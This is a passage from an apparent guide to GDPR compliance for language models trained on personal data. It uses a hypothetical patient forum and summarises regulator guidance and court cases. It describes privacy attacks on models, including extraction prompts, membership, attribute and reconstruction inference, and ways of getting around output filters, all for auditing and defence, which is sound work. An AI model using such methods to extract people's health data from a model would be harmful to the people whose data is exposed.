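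Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first. On facts learned in pre-training, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Facts learned in fine-tuning seemed easier to remove, which is mildly encouraging for the forum, because its model learned the posts in fine-tuning.

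These experiments tested methods from 2024 or earlier, and newer methods may hold up better. A supplier who claims this should be able to show test results after quantisation and further training.

### When retraining is required

Neither the CNIL nor the EDPB requires retraining after every request. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do against the feasibility and cost of the remedy. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase their data from a large language model that properly informs users about public roles. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In another example, a model for insurers reveals details of the financial settlement of someone's claim. The controller must in principle offer a solution, even though the person never objected to being in the training data.

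The forum is much closer to the insurer, and its costs are low. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Five passes through 200 million tokens make a billion tokens, so

6 × 8 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 33 hours, which costs roughly $100 at $3 an hour. Having nurses check the new model will cost far more, but the forum would struggle to call a few thousand dollars disproportionate when someone's medical history is at stake.

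The forum usually has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months if requests are complex or numerous, provided it tells the member. The CNIL lets controllers retrain periodically and handle several requests in one run. If the next run falls after the deadline, they can use a filter until then.

A filter can be a long-term solution where retraining is disproportionate, provided the controller shows that it works and that users can't get around it. The CNIL prefers filters that use general rules to detect personal data in any answer, rather than a list of people who have objected. With a list, a chatbot that refused to discuss just one nickname would hint that the person with that nickname was in the training data.

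The EDPB takes a similar approach to sensitive data that developers scrape unintentionally. It says developers should first improve their filters and, in the longer term, consider unlearning. The draft accepts unlearning as an alternative to filters or retraining only if the algorithms become able to guarantee deletion, and current results fall well short of that.

An article on Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that filters shouldn't count in the controller's favour when authorities balance interests, because the data stay in the weights and the filter only keeps them out of the output. The data do stay in the weights, but a filter should still count for something, because one that stops a neighbour from learning about a patient's illness reduces the effect on the patient. A developer who releases the weights has a much weaker case for relying on a filter.

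### False statements about real people

Correction raises a different problem, because a false statement need not come from anything in the training data. noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI about this.

noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes the first case, in which ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and OpenAI refused to correct or erase it. According to noyb, the company said it could block data on certain prompts, such as the man's name, but only by blocking all information about him.

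The second concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children and tried to kill a third. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was reviewing the case and looking for ways to reduce such errors.

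OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) tells users not to rely on the factual accuracy of its models' output. People can ask for a correction or removal, and the company considers these requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* says that the company weighs factors such as a person's public role and the sensitivity of the information. OpenAI asks for links to the chats and proof of identity, and says that it can't independently investigate disputed facts. A successful request stops the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses.

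noyb argues that this only hides false data that the company goes on processing, and that a disclaimer doesn't remove the duty to be accurate. The argument about the disclaimer is persuasive, since a warning to users does little for the man they are reading about. The argument about hidden data depends on the case. A wrong birth date could be in the weights, but the murder story was probably never there in a form that someone could delete, and retraining wouldn't reliably prevent another false story. noyb reports that ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after it began searching the web for information about people.

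Whether an invented statement counts as personal data is also disputed. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen argues that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. Holmen's complaint looks strong on that test, because ChatGPT presented the story as fact. The EDPB says in its draft on scraping that a model expected to output personal data should comply with the accuracy principle.

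Neither complaint has produced a decision. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the first moved from the Austrian authority to a complaint-handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission in January 2025. In autumn 2026, noyb's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending. The Irish authority had also taken the lead on the Norwegian complaint by June 2025, according to noyb, and Jansen reports that it was still handling that complaint in October 2026.

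The forum can measure accuracy from its chatbot's answers. Suppose the chatbot says that a named rheumatologist has lost her licence, although no post says so. The auditor asks about her in 50 different ways, 20 times each, and 140 of the 1,000 answers repeat the claim. The forum then instructs the chatbot not to answer questions about named doctors, and the count falls to zero. The auditor should also ask about "the rheumatologist in Harwick", because the instruction may not block questions that leave out her name.

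### Copies and descendants

Deleting data from an open-weight model does not remove it from models that other people have already derived from that one. The CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte* distinguishes four ways to derive a model: fine-tuning the original on new data, quantising it, adding an adapter (usually a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour), or merging it with another model. A model made in any of these ways may retain data that the original memorised.

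The forum's model is such a descendant. If the original developer removes someone's data and publishes a new version, the forum's model does not change until the forum downloads that version and repeats its fine-tuning.

The CNIL's Genmod tool helps trace these relationships. The CNIL's *Open source AI project* describes the tool's purpose as preparing for people to exercise their rights. A user enters a model published on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and sees its ancestors and descendants. In August 2026, the CNIL added an English version and weekly data updates, and a search of a model's whole family now takes about 20 seconds on average.

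Genmod produces a list of models to check, but it can't detect whether a particular descendant has memorised anything. Because it relies on public data, it also can't show companies' private copies. It doesn't give the original developer any power over the descendants either. The CNIL therefore recommends encouraging recipients to delete old versions, and suggests contracts that require users to keep to a regularly updated version. For datasets, Article 19 already requires a controller to tell recipients about an erasure unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

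### One request from start to finish

Suppose a member with 400 posts writes, "Stop using my posts for AI, delete what the model knows about me, and send me what you have." The forum could complete the request within a month.

1. **Day 1: identity.** She wrote from her logged-in account, so the forum has no reasonable doubt about who she is and shouldn't ask for a passport. If she had written from an unknown email address, a confirmation sent through the account would be enough.
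2. **Day 2: scope.** The forum tells her that it understands the request to cover the training data, the chatbot's model and the flagging tool. It asks whether her posts should stay on the website. She says yes, because other patients still reply to them.
3. **Day 6: access.** She receives her posts, the labels attached to them, her flagging scores, and the names of a cloud firm and a university that received copies.
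4. **Day 9: the dataset.** A search by post number finds all 400 posts. A search by text finds 63 quotations in other members' replies and 12 rewritten versions in an experimental file. The forum removes all of them from its training files and adds her account number to a list that every future training script checks.
5. **Day 11: the model.** The auditor calculates the probability of each of her posts and finds five passages that the chatbot could plausibly reproduce. The forum filters them the same day.
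6. **Day 20: retraining.** The forum starts again from the downloaded model with the cleaned file. The auditor repeats the five tests, and her posts now score like those of members the model never trained on.
7. **Day 26: old copies.** The forum deletes the previous weights, including backups, saved checkpoints and a quantised copy on a test laptop. The university confirms that it has deleted her posts.
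8. **Day 28: reply.** The forum tells her what it deleted and when, and that her posts remain on the public site, where strangers could still copy them.

The evidence file needs the dates, the search results, fingerprints of the old and new training files, the training log, the test results and the university's confirmation. It shouldn't contain the 400 posts, because the forum would then be keeping the posts to prove it had deleted them. If she had also wanted her posts removed from the website, the auditor would have had to finish the tests before the forum erased the last copy.

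## Documenting the audit, deciding and retesting

The forum now has measurements from its tests, and someone has to use them to make a decision and record the reasons. To decide whether a model is anonymous, a company can follow the step-by-step procedure in the how-to sheet on the status of AI models from the CNIL, the French authority. According to its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), the CNIL consulted the public from June 2024 and drew on the replies when it wrote the sheet. The forum's figures in this section are again invented.

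### When attack tests are necessary

Anyone who trains a model on personal data has to analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model itself. The CNIL expects this analysis to include attack tests in most cases, and lists nine indicators that make them necessary.

| Indicator | What the forum finds |
|---|---|
| Precise, identifying data | 8.2% of posts contain a direct identifier |
| Rare or unusual data | 48,700 members have a unique combination of details |
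| Repeated text | The ferry worker's description of her illness appears six times |
| Many parameters for the amount of data | 40 parameters for every token |
| Overfitting | The model's error is 9% lower on training posts than on held-out ones |
| No formal guarantee, such as differential privacy | None for the fine-tuning |
| Personal data in fine-tuning | 73% of posts contain health information |
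| A function that produces text like the training text | A chatbot that writes advice for patients |
| Published attacks on similar models | Furukawa and Oprea recovered personal details from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters |

The forum has all nine, but one can be enough. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model predicts lung cancer from patients' location, medical history and habits. Few patients come from certain areas, so their records stand out, and an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether they have cancer. The CNIL considers these rare records alone a sufficient reason to test.

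A developer who finds none of the indicators still has to look more closely, because the model may still have memorised data. In practice, a controller can use the list to justify testing, but hardly ever to justify not testing.

### Starting with easy attacks

The CNIL recommends starting with attacks that take little skill and moving on to harder ones. When an attack succeeds, the controller identifies the type of data it extracted, then decides whether to stop or continue.

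In the CNIL's example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports, so that it can help write consultation reports. Simple queries then extract personal data from the public text, but nothing from the medical reports. If the hospital stops testing there, it has to assume that simple queries could extract the medical reports too, and protect the model accordingly. If it continues with stronger attacks, it may find that the medical reports are much less exposed than that. Further testing can't show that the model is anonymous, because simple queries have already extracted personal data from it.

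Suppose the forum's tester asks a few plain questions and the model gives a journalist's home address, which the original developer had probably scraped. The forum should continue testing, because it needs to know which members are most exposed and whether its filter protects them. Stopping after one afternoon and assuming that every member's illness is easy to extract would save about three weeks, and might suit a company whose fine-tuning data are no more sensitive than the address.

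The ranking of attacks by difficulty can change quickly. AI agents can now program attacks that used to require a specialist, so the forum should record what each attack cost to run instead of relying on an old label such as "advanced".

### Testing the system instead of the model

A company whose model isn't anonymous can still try to show that using the system built around it falls outside the GDPR. The CNIL always expects attack tests for this claim.

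Even a malicious user must have no realistic way to access the model directly or recover it through the system, so the tests include attempts to obtain the weights. The provider can also restrict access, alter the model's answers, encrypt the weights and log their use. If a provider claims that the use of its system is outside the GDPR, the CNIL recommends giving users enough documentation to check that claim.

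The forum's chatbot fails because its filter let through three leaks about two members in 20,000 prompts. Passing would help the forum less than it would help a clinic that rented access to the chatbot, because the forum would still hold the posts and the weights. If the chatbot passed, the clinic could use it without processing the members' data inside the model, although the clinic would still be responsible for whatever its own patients typed.

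### What belongs in the file

The EDPB's 2024 opinion lists the documents that an authority should ideally find when a controller claims that its model is anonymous. The list also works well for models that aren't anonymous.

| Document | The forum's version |
|---|---|
| The DPIA, or the reasons for not doing one | Separate assessments of the chatbot and the flagging tool |
| Advice from the data protection officer | The dated advice, and management's reasons wherever it disagreed |
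| Measures taken at the design stage, for each data source, with the threat model and risk assessment behind them | Filters for the forum's own posts and for the archive it bought in 2019 |
| Measures taken later in the model's life | Deduplication logs, filter versions, proof that old weights are gone |
| Evidence that the model resists attacks | Leak rates, with reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly |
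| What the controller told deployers and the people concerned about remaining risks | The notice to members and the instructions to staff |

A *data protection officer* (DPO) advises an organisation on data protection and monitors its compliance. The GDPR requires an organisation to appoint one if its core activities include large-scale processing of health data, so the forum needs one. A *threat model* describes who might attack, what they can access and what they already know. The forum's threat model includes a neighbour who can join and read posts, and an employee who can copy the weights.

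An authority can learn very little from an entry that says only "We tested for leaks and found none." A useful entry would record that two testers from an outside firm sent 20,000 prompts to version 14 of the model between 2 and 6 March, at the chatbot's normal settings, without access to the developer's pre-training text. It would also give the matching rule, the result and the date on which the forum set its limits. The file has to include every test the forum started. If the forum runs five attacks and files only the three that found nothing, the file is misleading, even though each report may be accurate.

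Poor records can breach the duty of accountability. The EDPB adds that an authority that can't confirm a claim of anonymity should also consider whether the controller complied with the rest of the GDPR. This could be expensive for a company that published no privacy notice and handled no erasure requests because it believed the law didn't apply to its model. The duty to document covers training even when the training is meant to anonymise data.

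Two expert reports that the EDPB commissioned can help organise the work. In Gemma Galdon Clavell's checklist for AI auditing, the auditor first documents the model and maps the system, then identifies where bias can enter and tests for it. In Isabel Barberá's 2025 report on privacy risks in large language models, the assessor traces the flow of data, rates each risk by probability and severity, and selects measures to reduce it. The checklist suits the flagging tool better, while the risk report suits the chatbot and includes a customer-service chatbot among its worked examples. Both present their authors' views, not the Board's official position, and neither specifies what leak rate the forum may accept.

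### PANAME, a shared set of tests

Companies that want to run these attacks often have to assemble them from research code. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) describes three obstacles: a large and scattered literature, code that needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and no standard way to program the tests. PANAME, short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, is a software library meant to remove these obstacles. The CNIL leads the project and provides the legal framework. PEReN, a French government unit for digital regulation, does most of the programming. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria provides the scientific direction.

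The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteer testers, explains membership inference and two other families of attack. In *attribute inference*, an attacker who knows someone's age, sex and postcode tries several incomes and sees which one makes the model most confident. In *reconstruction*, the attacker starts from noise and changes it step by step until the model classifies it as, for example, a particular person's face. The CNIL describes reconstruction for classifiers; if the model generates text, a tester can prompt it instead.

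The call asked volunteers whether the library could load their models directly, reach them through an internal interface, or read saved predictions. It also asked whether they could supply internal values, such as the model's error on a text, and reference models trained with and without certain data. The forum already has 20 suitable reference models. A company that rents a closed model usually couldn't supply internal values or reference models, so it could run fewer of the attacks.

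Participation was unpaid and open to public and private organisations established in the EU. The trials were to start with a workshop on 13 April 2026. According to Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, the partners published the first version on 7 December 2026.

Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, an article prepared with AI assistance, reports that about thirty companies tried the library before its release. The software divides an audit into five steps: connecting to the model, setting up the dataset, running the attacks, calculating risk measures and generating a report. It can connect to services with an OpenAI-style interface and to models stored in GGUF, a common file format for running open-weight models locally. The partners warn that a clean result can't rule out leaks. They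 plan a scientific challenge and a practical workshop in early 2027.

PANAME should make it cheaper to repeat a test in the same way, and a controller will find it harder to argue that it could not afford testing when the CNIL offers a free tool. The forum still has to choose the attackers, the texts and the limits. A standard report could look complete even if nobody had checked whether other members' replies quote the ferry worker's posts.

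### The audit's own use of personal data

A successful attack reveals personal data to the tester, so the CNIL warns that PANAME tests can count as processing under the GDPR. Each volunteer was the controller for its own tests and had to document a legal basis for them. Volunteers could use only lawfully obtained models and data, and could not base a decision about any individual on the results. The CNIL also called for safeguards such as a secure environment, access limited to authorised people, and a record of what the testers did.

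The CNIL thought the trials could count as scientific research, which the GDPR presumes to be compatible with the original purpose of the processing. It pointed to the common method, the public partners and the plan to share the results. The forum's internal audit has few of these features, so the forum shouldn't assume the same argument applies. The forum would do better to describe the testing in the consent form for training.

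The forum doesn't train on held-out members' posts, but it does run them through the model and score them. It should therefore pick these members at random from those who agreed and exclude anyone who refused.

The forum can also limit what the audit exposes:

- Testers work on the forum's own machines and send no posts to outside AI services.
- They record each leak by post number, type of data and probability, without copying the text into the report.
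- They delete the raw answers 30 days after a second person has confirmed the leaks.
- Staff who review flagged members can't see the test results.

A list of the members whom an attack identifies most reliably would be valuable to an attacker, so it needs at least as much protection as the posts.

### Who sets the limits and who runs the tests

The law leaves the numerical limits to the controller. The forum's management should set them, because the company answers for the result and the people who built the model have an interest in lenient limits. Management should first consult the DPO and some patients, who may care far more about a leaked HIV diagnosis than about a leaked hay fever remedy. Article 35 of the GDPR tells controllers to seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate. The DPO shouldn't set the limits, since they would then have to monitor their own decision.

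Two competent teams can disagree about the same model unless someone fixes the method in advance. *Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases* gives the example of VaultGemma, a model in which Google's test detected no memorisation. A workshop analysis by Diwan, Wang and Alabi used different prompts and reported that the model reproduced 7.6% of 15,000 targeted passages exactly and 12.6% approximately. Their passages came from the Pile, a public text collection, while Google's came from the model's training data, so the two tests may not measure the same thing. The pre-registration article proposes that developers sign a statement at release listing the tests that could prove their privacy claims wrong. The forum could do this on a small scale by giving the DPO its prompt selection rules, matching rules and limits before the first test.

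The GDPR doesn't require an outside auditor. Who controls the method matters more than whether the auditor is external, because an outside firm that hopes for next year's contract may be no more independent than the forum's own security team. The auditor should choose the canaries and keep the list secret from the developers until the test is over. The report should go to management and the DPO at the same time. The developers may correct factual errors in it, but they shouldn't be able to remove a finding.

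Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, a review of the book *Auditing AI*, warns that audits, already the main means of regulating AI, could become the only one and lose their force as people use them more. An audit is a poor substitute for some decisions. For example, the forum couldn't learn from a low leak rate whether its patients want a chatbot trained on their posts at all.

### A decision for the forum

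Suppose management set two conditions before the tests. The chatbot must not reveal any member's health information in its answers to 20,000 prompts, and staff must form their own view before suspending anyone. Management could then sign the following decision about the model trained on all 2 million posts.

| Finding | Uncertainty | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Without its filter, the model revealed data about 14 members. | Other prompts would probably expose more. | Treat the weights as personal data and give nobody a copy. |
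| The filter let through three leaks about two members. | The 95% interval is about one to nine leaks per 20,000 prompts. | Don't open this chatbot. |
| An attack revealed that about 1,300 members' posts were in the training data. | The true number could be about 60 lower or 30 higher. | Make fewer passes through the data and test again. |
| Nurses accepted 81% of this model's answers, and 80% from a model trained on 400,000 posts without names or personal stories. | The larger model could be up to 4.5 points better or 2.5 points worse. | Use the smaller amount of data. |
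| 22,000 members gave explicit consent to training. | Their posts may still describe relatives who didn't. | Train only on these members' posts, without details about other people. |
| Only 14% of flags were correct, and the tool wrongly flagged 15% of harmless members who write in dialect or a second language, against 4% of others. | Chance can't explain a gap this large in groups of this size. | Don't use the flagging tool. |
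| Staff would suspend 41 of 100 members marked as flagged, and 12 of 100 others. | The true difference is probably between 17 and 41 points. | In any new trial, staff record their own view before they see a flag. |

Each row needs a named person and a deadline. The decision should apply only to this version of the model and the uses listed in the decision. Otherwise, a product manager could cite it a year later to support a version or use that nobody tested.

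The forum then trains a new model on 400,000 posts by members who agreed, and the complete chatbot produces no leaks in 20,000 fresh prompts. The upper 95% limit is still about three leaks per 20,000 answers, and members ask 20,000 questions a week. The forum therefore can't call the chatbot's use anonymous on this evidence, but it doesn't need to, because it has explicit consent and accepts that the GDPR applies. It can weigh the remaining risk against the benefit and start with a three-month trial of 500 volunteers, ending it at the first confirmed leak of health information.

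If the DPIA still shows a high risk after all the safeguards, Article 36 requires the forum to consult the supervisory authority before processing starts, so management can't accept the risk on its own. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can take another six weeks in complex cases.

### When to test again

The CNIL recommends that providers regularly check whether their analysis still holds, in light of new attack techniques, but sets no interval. The forum could repeat its tests after any of these events:

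- it trains the model further, replaces the starting model or makes a quantised copy;
- it changes the filter, the chatbot's instructions or what the chatbot can search;
- it opens the chatbot to more people or plans to share the weights;
- researchers publish an attack that works on a similar model;
- a member reports a leak.

If none of these happens within six months, the forum should test anyway. The CNIL also considers it good practice to give users a way to report incidents, such as a button in the chat window.

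A few hundred prompts may be enough to retest a minor change, as long as the forum runs the whole set before each new model goes live. Test prompts also become less useful once developers have tuned the filter to them. Suppose the developers adjust the filter until it stops all 60 leaks from the original test. On 20,000 new prompts, the model produces 50 leaks without the filter, and the filter misses 11 of them. The auditor therefore needs to keep some prompts secret and write new ones for each retest.

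It would help to run new attacks on old models too, because this shows whether a worse result comes from the model or from a better attack. The forum can't keep every old model for this purpose, since some contain posts it has had to erase, but it can keep the prompts and scores.

### If an attack succeeds later

Suppose that, eight months after the launch, a researcher emails the forum to say she has found a way of phrasing questions that makes the chatbot reveal the illnesses of nine members. The forum should switch the chatbot off, or block the method if it can do so reliably, and find out whether anyone else has used the method. The CNIL also expects the provider to assess whether a personal data breach has occurred under Article 33 of the GDPR.

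Here the answer is clearly yes, because the researcher has learned about the illnesses of people who never agreed to tell her. The forum has to record the breach. It must also notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The 72 hours include weekends, so the forum should aim to notify the authority by 6 p.m. on Monday. It can send what it knows by then and add details later. A leak of health information is likely to put people at high risk, so Article 34 also requires the forum to inform the affected members without undue delay.

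The forum runs the method itself to find out who is affected, and it works for 31 members. Its logs show that 12 of them appeared in answers, nine to the researcher and three to another user two weeks earlier. But the logs cover only the last 30 days, so the forum can't tell whether the other 19 appeared in earlier answers. The cautious choice is to inform all 31. Keeping logs for longer would have given a clearer answer, but the forum would also have stored months of members' questions about their symptoms.

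A provider isn't always at fault for a breach. The CNIL says a provider may escape liability if it had concluded, after a sufficient and well-documented analysis, that its model was anonymous, if an unforeseeable advance then made extraction possible, and if it responded properly. The forum never claimed anonymity, but its file can still help show that its security was appropriate when it launched the chatbot. The defence would be weak if the researcher had merely paraphrased ordinary questions and the forum had never tested paraphrases.

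In a serious case, the CNIL may require the provider to retrain or remove the model. The forum can retrain its model in a day or two at little cost. If it had given the university a copy of the weights, it would also have to persuade the university to delete them.

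## What authorities and courts have required so far

An authority that investigates the forum will probably ask for its documents before its model. Authorities and courts decided the data protection cases below on the basis of dates, privacy notices and the balance of interests, not extraction or membership tests. A court in Munich did rely on reproduced training text to decide a copyright case.

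### OpenAI's legal basis came too late

Italy's authority, the Garante Privacy, began investigating ChatGPT after a bug on 20 March 2023 showed some users the titles of other people's chats. On 30 March, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on nine conditions. For example, OpenAI had to explain its training to people who had never used ChatGPT and give them a way to object.

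Garante Privacy's final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called this the first GDPR fine for generative AI.

The Garante concluded that OpenAI breached Articles 5(2) and 6 of the GDPR because it couldn't prove it had chosen a legal basis for training before it opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI said it had relied on legitimate interest, but the first draft of its DPIA was dated 24 February 2023. Its legitimate-interest assessment was undated, and the company later said it had finished the first draft of that on 24 February too. The Garante left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training at all.

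OpenAI replied that the GDPR did not apply until people in the EU discovered the service and started using it. The Garante rejected this because the test is whether a company intends to offer a service to people in the EU, and OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use chatbot online for the whole world. The forum would have the same problem if it signed its assessment a week after the first training run, however good the assessment was.

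The Garante also criticised OpenAI's privacy notice of March 2023. The notice was only in English, and in it OpenAI told users that their content helped to "improve" or "develop" the service. The authority found that readers wouldn't understand from this that their content was used to train a generative model. OpenAI pointed to the research papers and technical documents it had published since 2019, but the Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would look for them. If the forum promised only to "improve our services" in its old notices, those notices have the same weakness.

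OpenAI said during the case that it used software to remove personal information during fine-tuning and trained the model not to reveal private details. The decision also covers deduplication, which OpenAI reportedly presented as a way to make the model learn only from information that appears several times on the web, so that it would pick up less about ordinary people. This differs from ordinary deduplication, which removes repeated copies. The measure deserved testing because, although such a filter would exclude many one-off posts, it would keep the repeated text that models memorise most. The Garante didn't need to find out which effect was stronger to reach its finding on the legal basis, because the missing documents were enough.

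### Why a court in Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante no longer had the power to make it.

Under the GDPR's *one-stop-shop*, a company that processes data across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act on its own territory. On 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante then referred the issues it considered ongoing to the Irish authority and kept the breaches it considered finished.

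The court held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing breaches. The court disagreed because the opinion describes its questions as "mainly" concerning such breaches, and the court took that to mean the opinion could also cover finished ones. The court also objected that the Garante's distinction would force judges to examine the merits of a case just to find out which authority could decide it.

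*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that the court never explained how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland can't punish that conduct, no authority can. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat all the pending cases by setting up an EU establishment and having it recognised before the authorities reached their decisions. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) is more optimistic and presumes that the Irish authority will take up the allegations.

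An advantage of the court's rule is that a date determines which authority is competent. The critics are right that the judgment may leave a gap, but only an Irish decision or a ruling from the Court of Justice would show whether it does.

The court didn't examine whether OpenAI had a legal basis, so the annulment doesn't establish that the training was lawful. After the ruling, Garante Privacy removed its decision from its website, "temporarily" according to the notice there. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the authority had received the ruling without the reasons and said it couldn't yet assess whether to appeal. The annulled decision isn't binding, but it is still a useful guide to which documents an authority asks for and how closely it checks their dates.

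### Replika and its "de-identified" conversations

Replika is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante blocked it in Italy in February 2023, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) ruled against Luka, the American company behind it. Luka's privacy notice mentioned contract, consent and other legal grounds without linking any of them to a particular use of data. Neither the notice nor the company's other documents showed that, by 2 February 2023, Luka had chosen a legal basis for developing its language model. Luka also had no system for checking users' ages at that time. The impact assessment it sent to the authority was undated and unsigned.

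Luka has challenged the €5 million fine in court. It had told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead authority. But it gave no company name, address or registration document, so the Garante kept the case. The objection that succeeded against the OpenAI fine is therefore weaker here, unless Luka can produce better evidence of a Dutch establishment.

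Luka made a technical claim that an auditor could test. It said it developed its model with users' reactions and short snippets of their conversations. It said it removed names, addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers from the snippets and shuffled them, so that nobody could link them to a particular person. The forum would use much the same method if it masked and shuffled its posts. Luka would need the same regrouping and identification tests as the forum to support its claim.

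Luka also argued that people gave explicit consent to the processing of sensitive details by volunteering them. This is a poor argument for any controller to use, because someone who tells a chatbot about her depression wants an answer and hasn't agreed to any other use of what she wrote.

When Garante Privacy announced the fine in May 2025, it opened a second inquiry, into the whole life cycle of Replika's model. It asked Luka about its risk assessments, the types of data it used, and any anonymisation or pseudonymisation measures. This inquiry is more likely than the first to require a ruling on technical evidence.

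### Meta's training on public posts

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for Meta, persuaded the company in June 2024 to pause a plan to train language models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. It then made the request that led to the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta improved its notices and objection form during the pause, which lasted almost a year, and added de-identification and output filters.

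Meta announced in April 2025 that it would start training its AI on user data from 27 May. The judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, describes the data as public content from adult users, such as profile pictures, comments and activity in public groups, and their interactions with Meta's AI. The association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, arguing that Meta had no legal basis for the training and was also breaking the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services.

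The court refused on 23 May 2025. According to heise's *Urgent decision*, the court held that Meta didn't need consent, because Meta was pursuing a legitimate interest and had no equally effective alternative that intruded less on users. The judges had no doubt that training required large amounts of data and accepted that nobody could reliably anonymise such data completely. In the balancing test, they counted in Meta's favour that it had informed users the year before and that users could object. At first glance, the court also saw no unlawful combination of data from different services.

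German regulators took different positions within a few days. The Hamburg authority had opened an urgent procedure to stop the training on German users' data for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). At the hearing on 22 May, its head said that training on posts from after mid-2024 could be lawful, heise reports. An Austrian legal update from Facultas (2025) says he had no legal objection to the plan in general, and that the Irish authority would monitor the training but take no formal measures.

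The Cologne ruling is final in the urgent proceedings, but the court made only a preliminary examination, and the parties could still bring full proceedings. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from the Dutch foundation SOMI because the matter was no longer urgent, so that ruling adds little on the substance.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the Cologne decision convincing, and Taylor Wessing (2025) finds important guidance in it for any company that wants to train AI on customer data. The forum should be careful about relying on the decision, because the court accepted in general terms that Meta needed a great deal of data, whereas in the forum's own experiment a model trained on a fifth of its posts did almost as well. The balancing test is also harder to pass with patients' posts than with public Facebook posts.

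### X and LinkedIn

The Irish authority was much firmer with X, which had used its European users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 the authority made an urgent application to the Irish High Court, the first time any lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The case ended in September when X made this commitment permanent, so the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts for Grok.

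LinkedIn began training on its European members' profiles and public posts on 3 November 2025, after talks with the Irish authority. It relies on legitimate interest, leaves out private messages and lets members opt out. As with Meta, the authority influenced the plan but didn't formally rule on the legal basis.

Such negotiations can protect people faster than a fine that is contested in court for years. Italy's ban in 2023 similarly led OpenAI to introduce an objection form and age checks within weeks. But other companies can learn little from one company's undertaking about what the law requires of them. The forum can learn from Meta's revised plan which safeguards an authority was willing to accept, but not what leak rate it would allow or whether anyone checked that the filters work.

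### Lyrics in a model's weights

The clearest court ruling on whether a model can contain a text comes from a copyright case. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole.

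On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, regardless of the fact that the parameters were only probability values. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the model's output to match them by coincidence. An extraction test uses essentially the same reasoning, but the court relied on the length of the text instead of a control group. A forum auditor usually can't rely on length, because a town and a diagnosis are short enough to guess.

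According to the official text in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the operator of a model is liable for lyrics the model reproduces, although responsibility can pass to a user who provokes the output. Simple prompts don't count as provocation. Data protection law has no identical rule, but the distinction is another reason for an auditor to report leaks from ordinary questions separately from those that required a hostile prompt.

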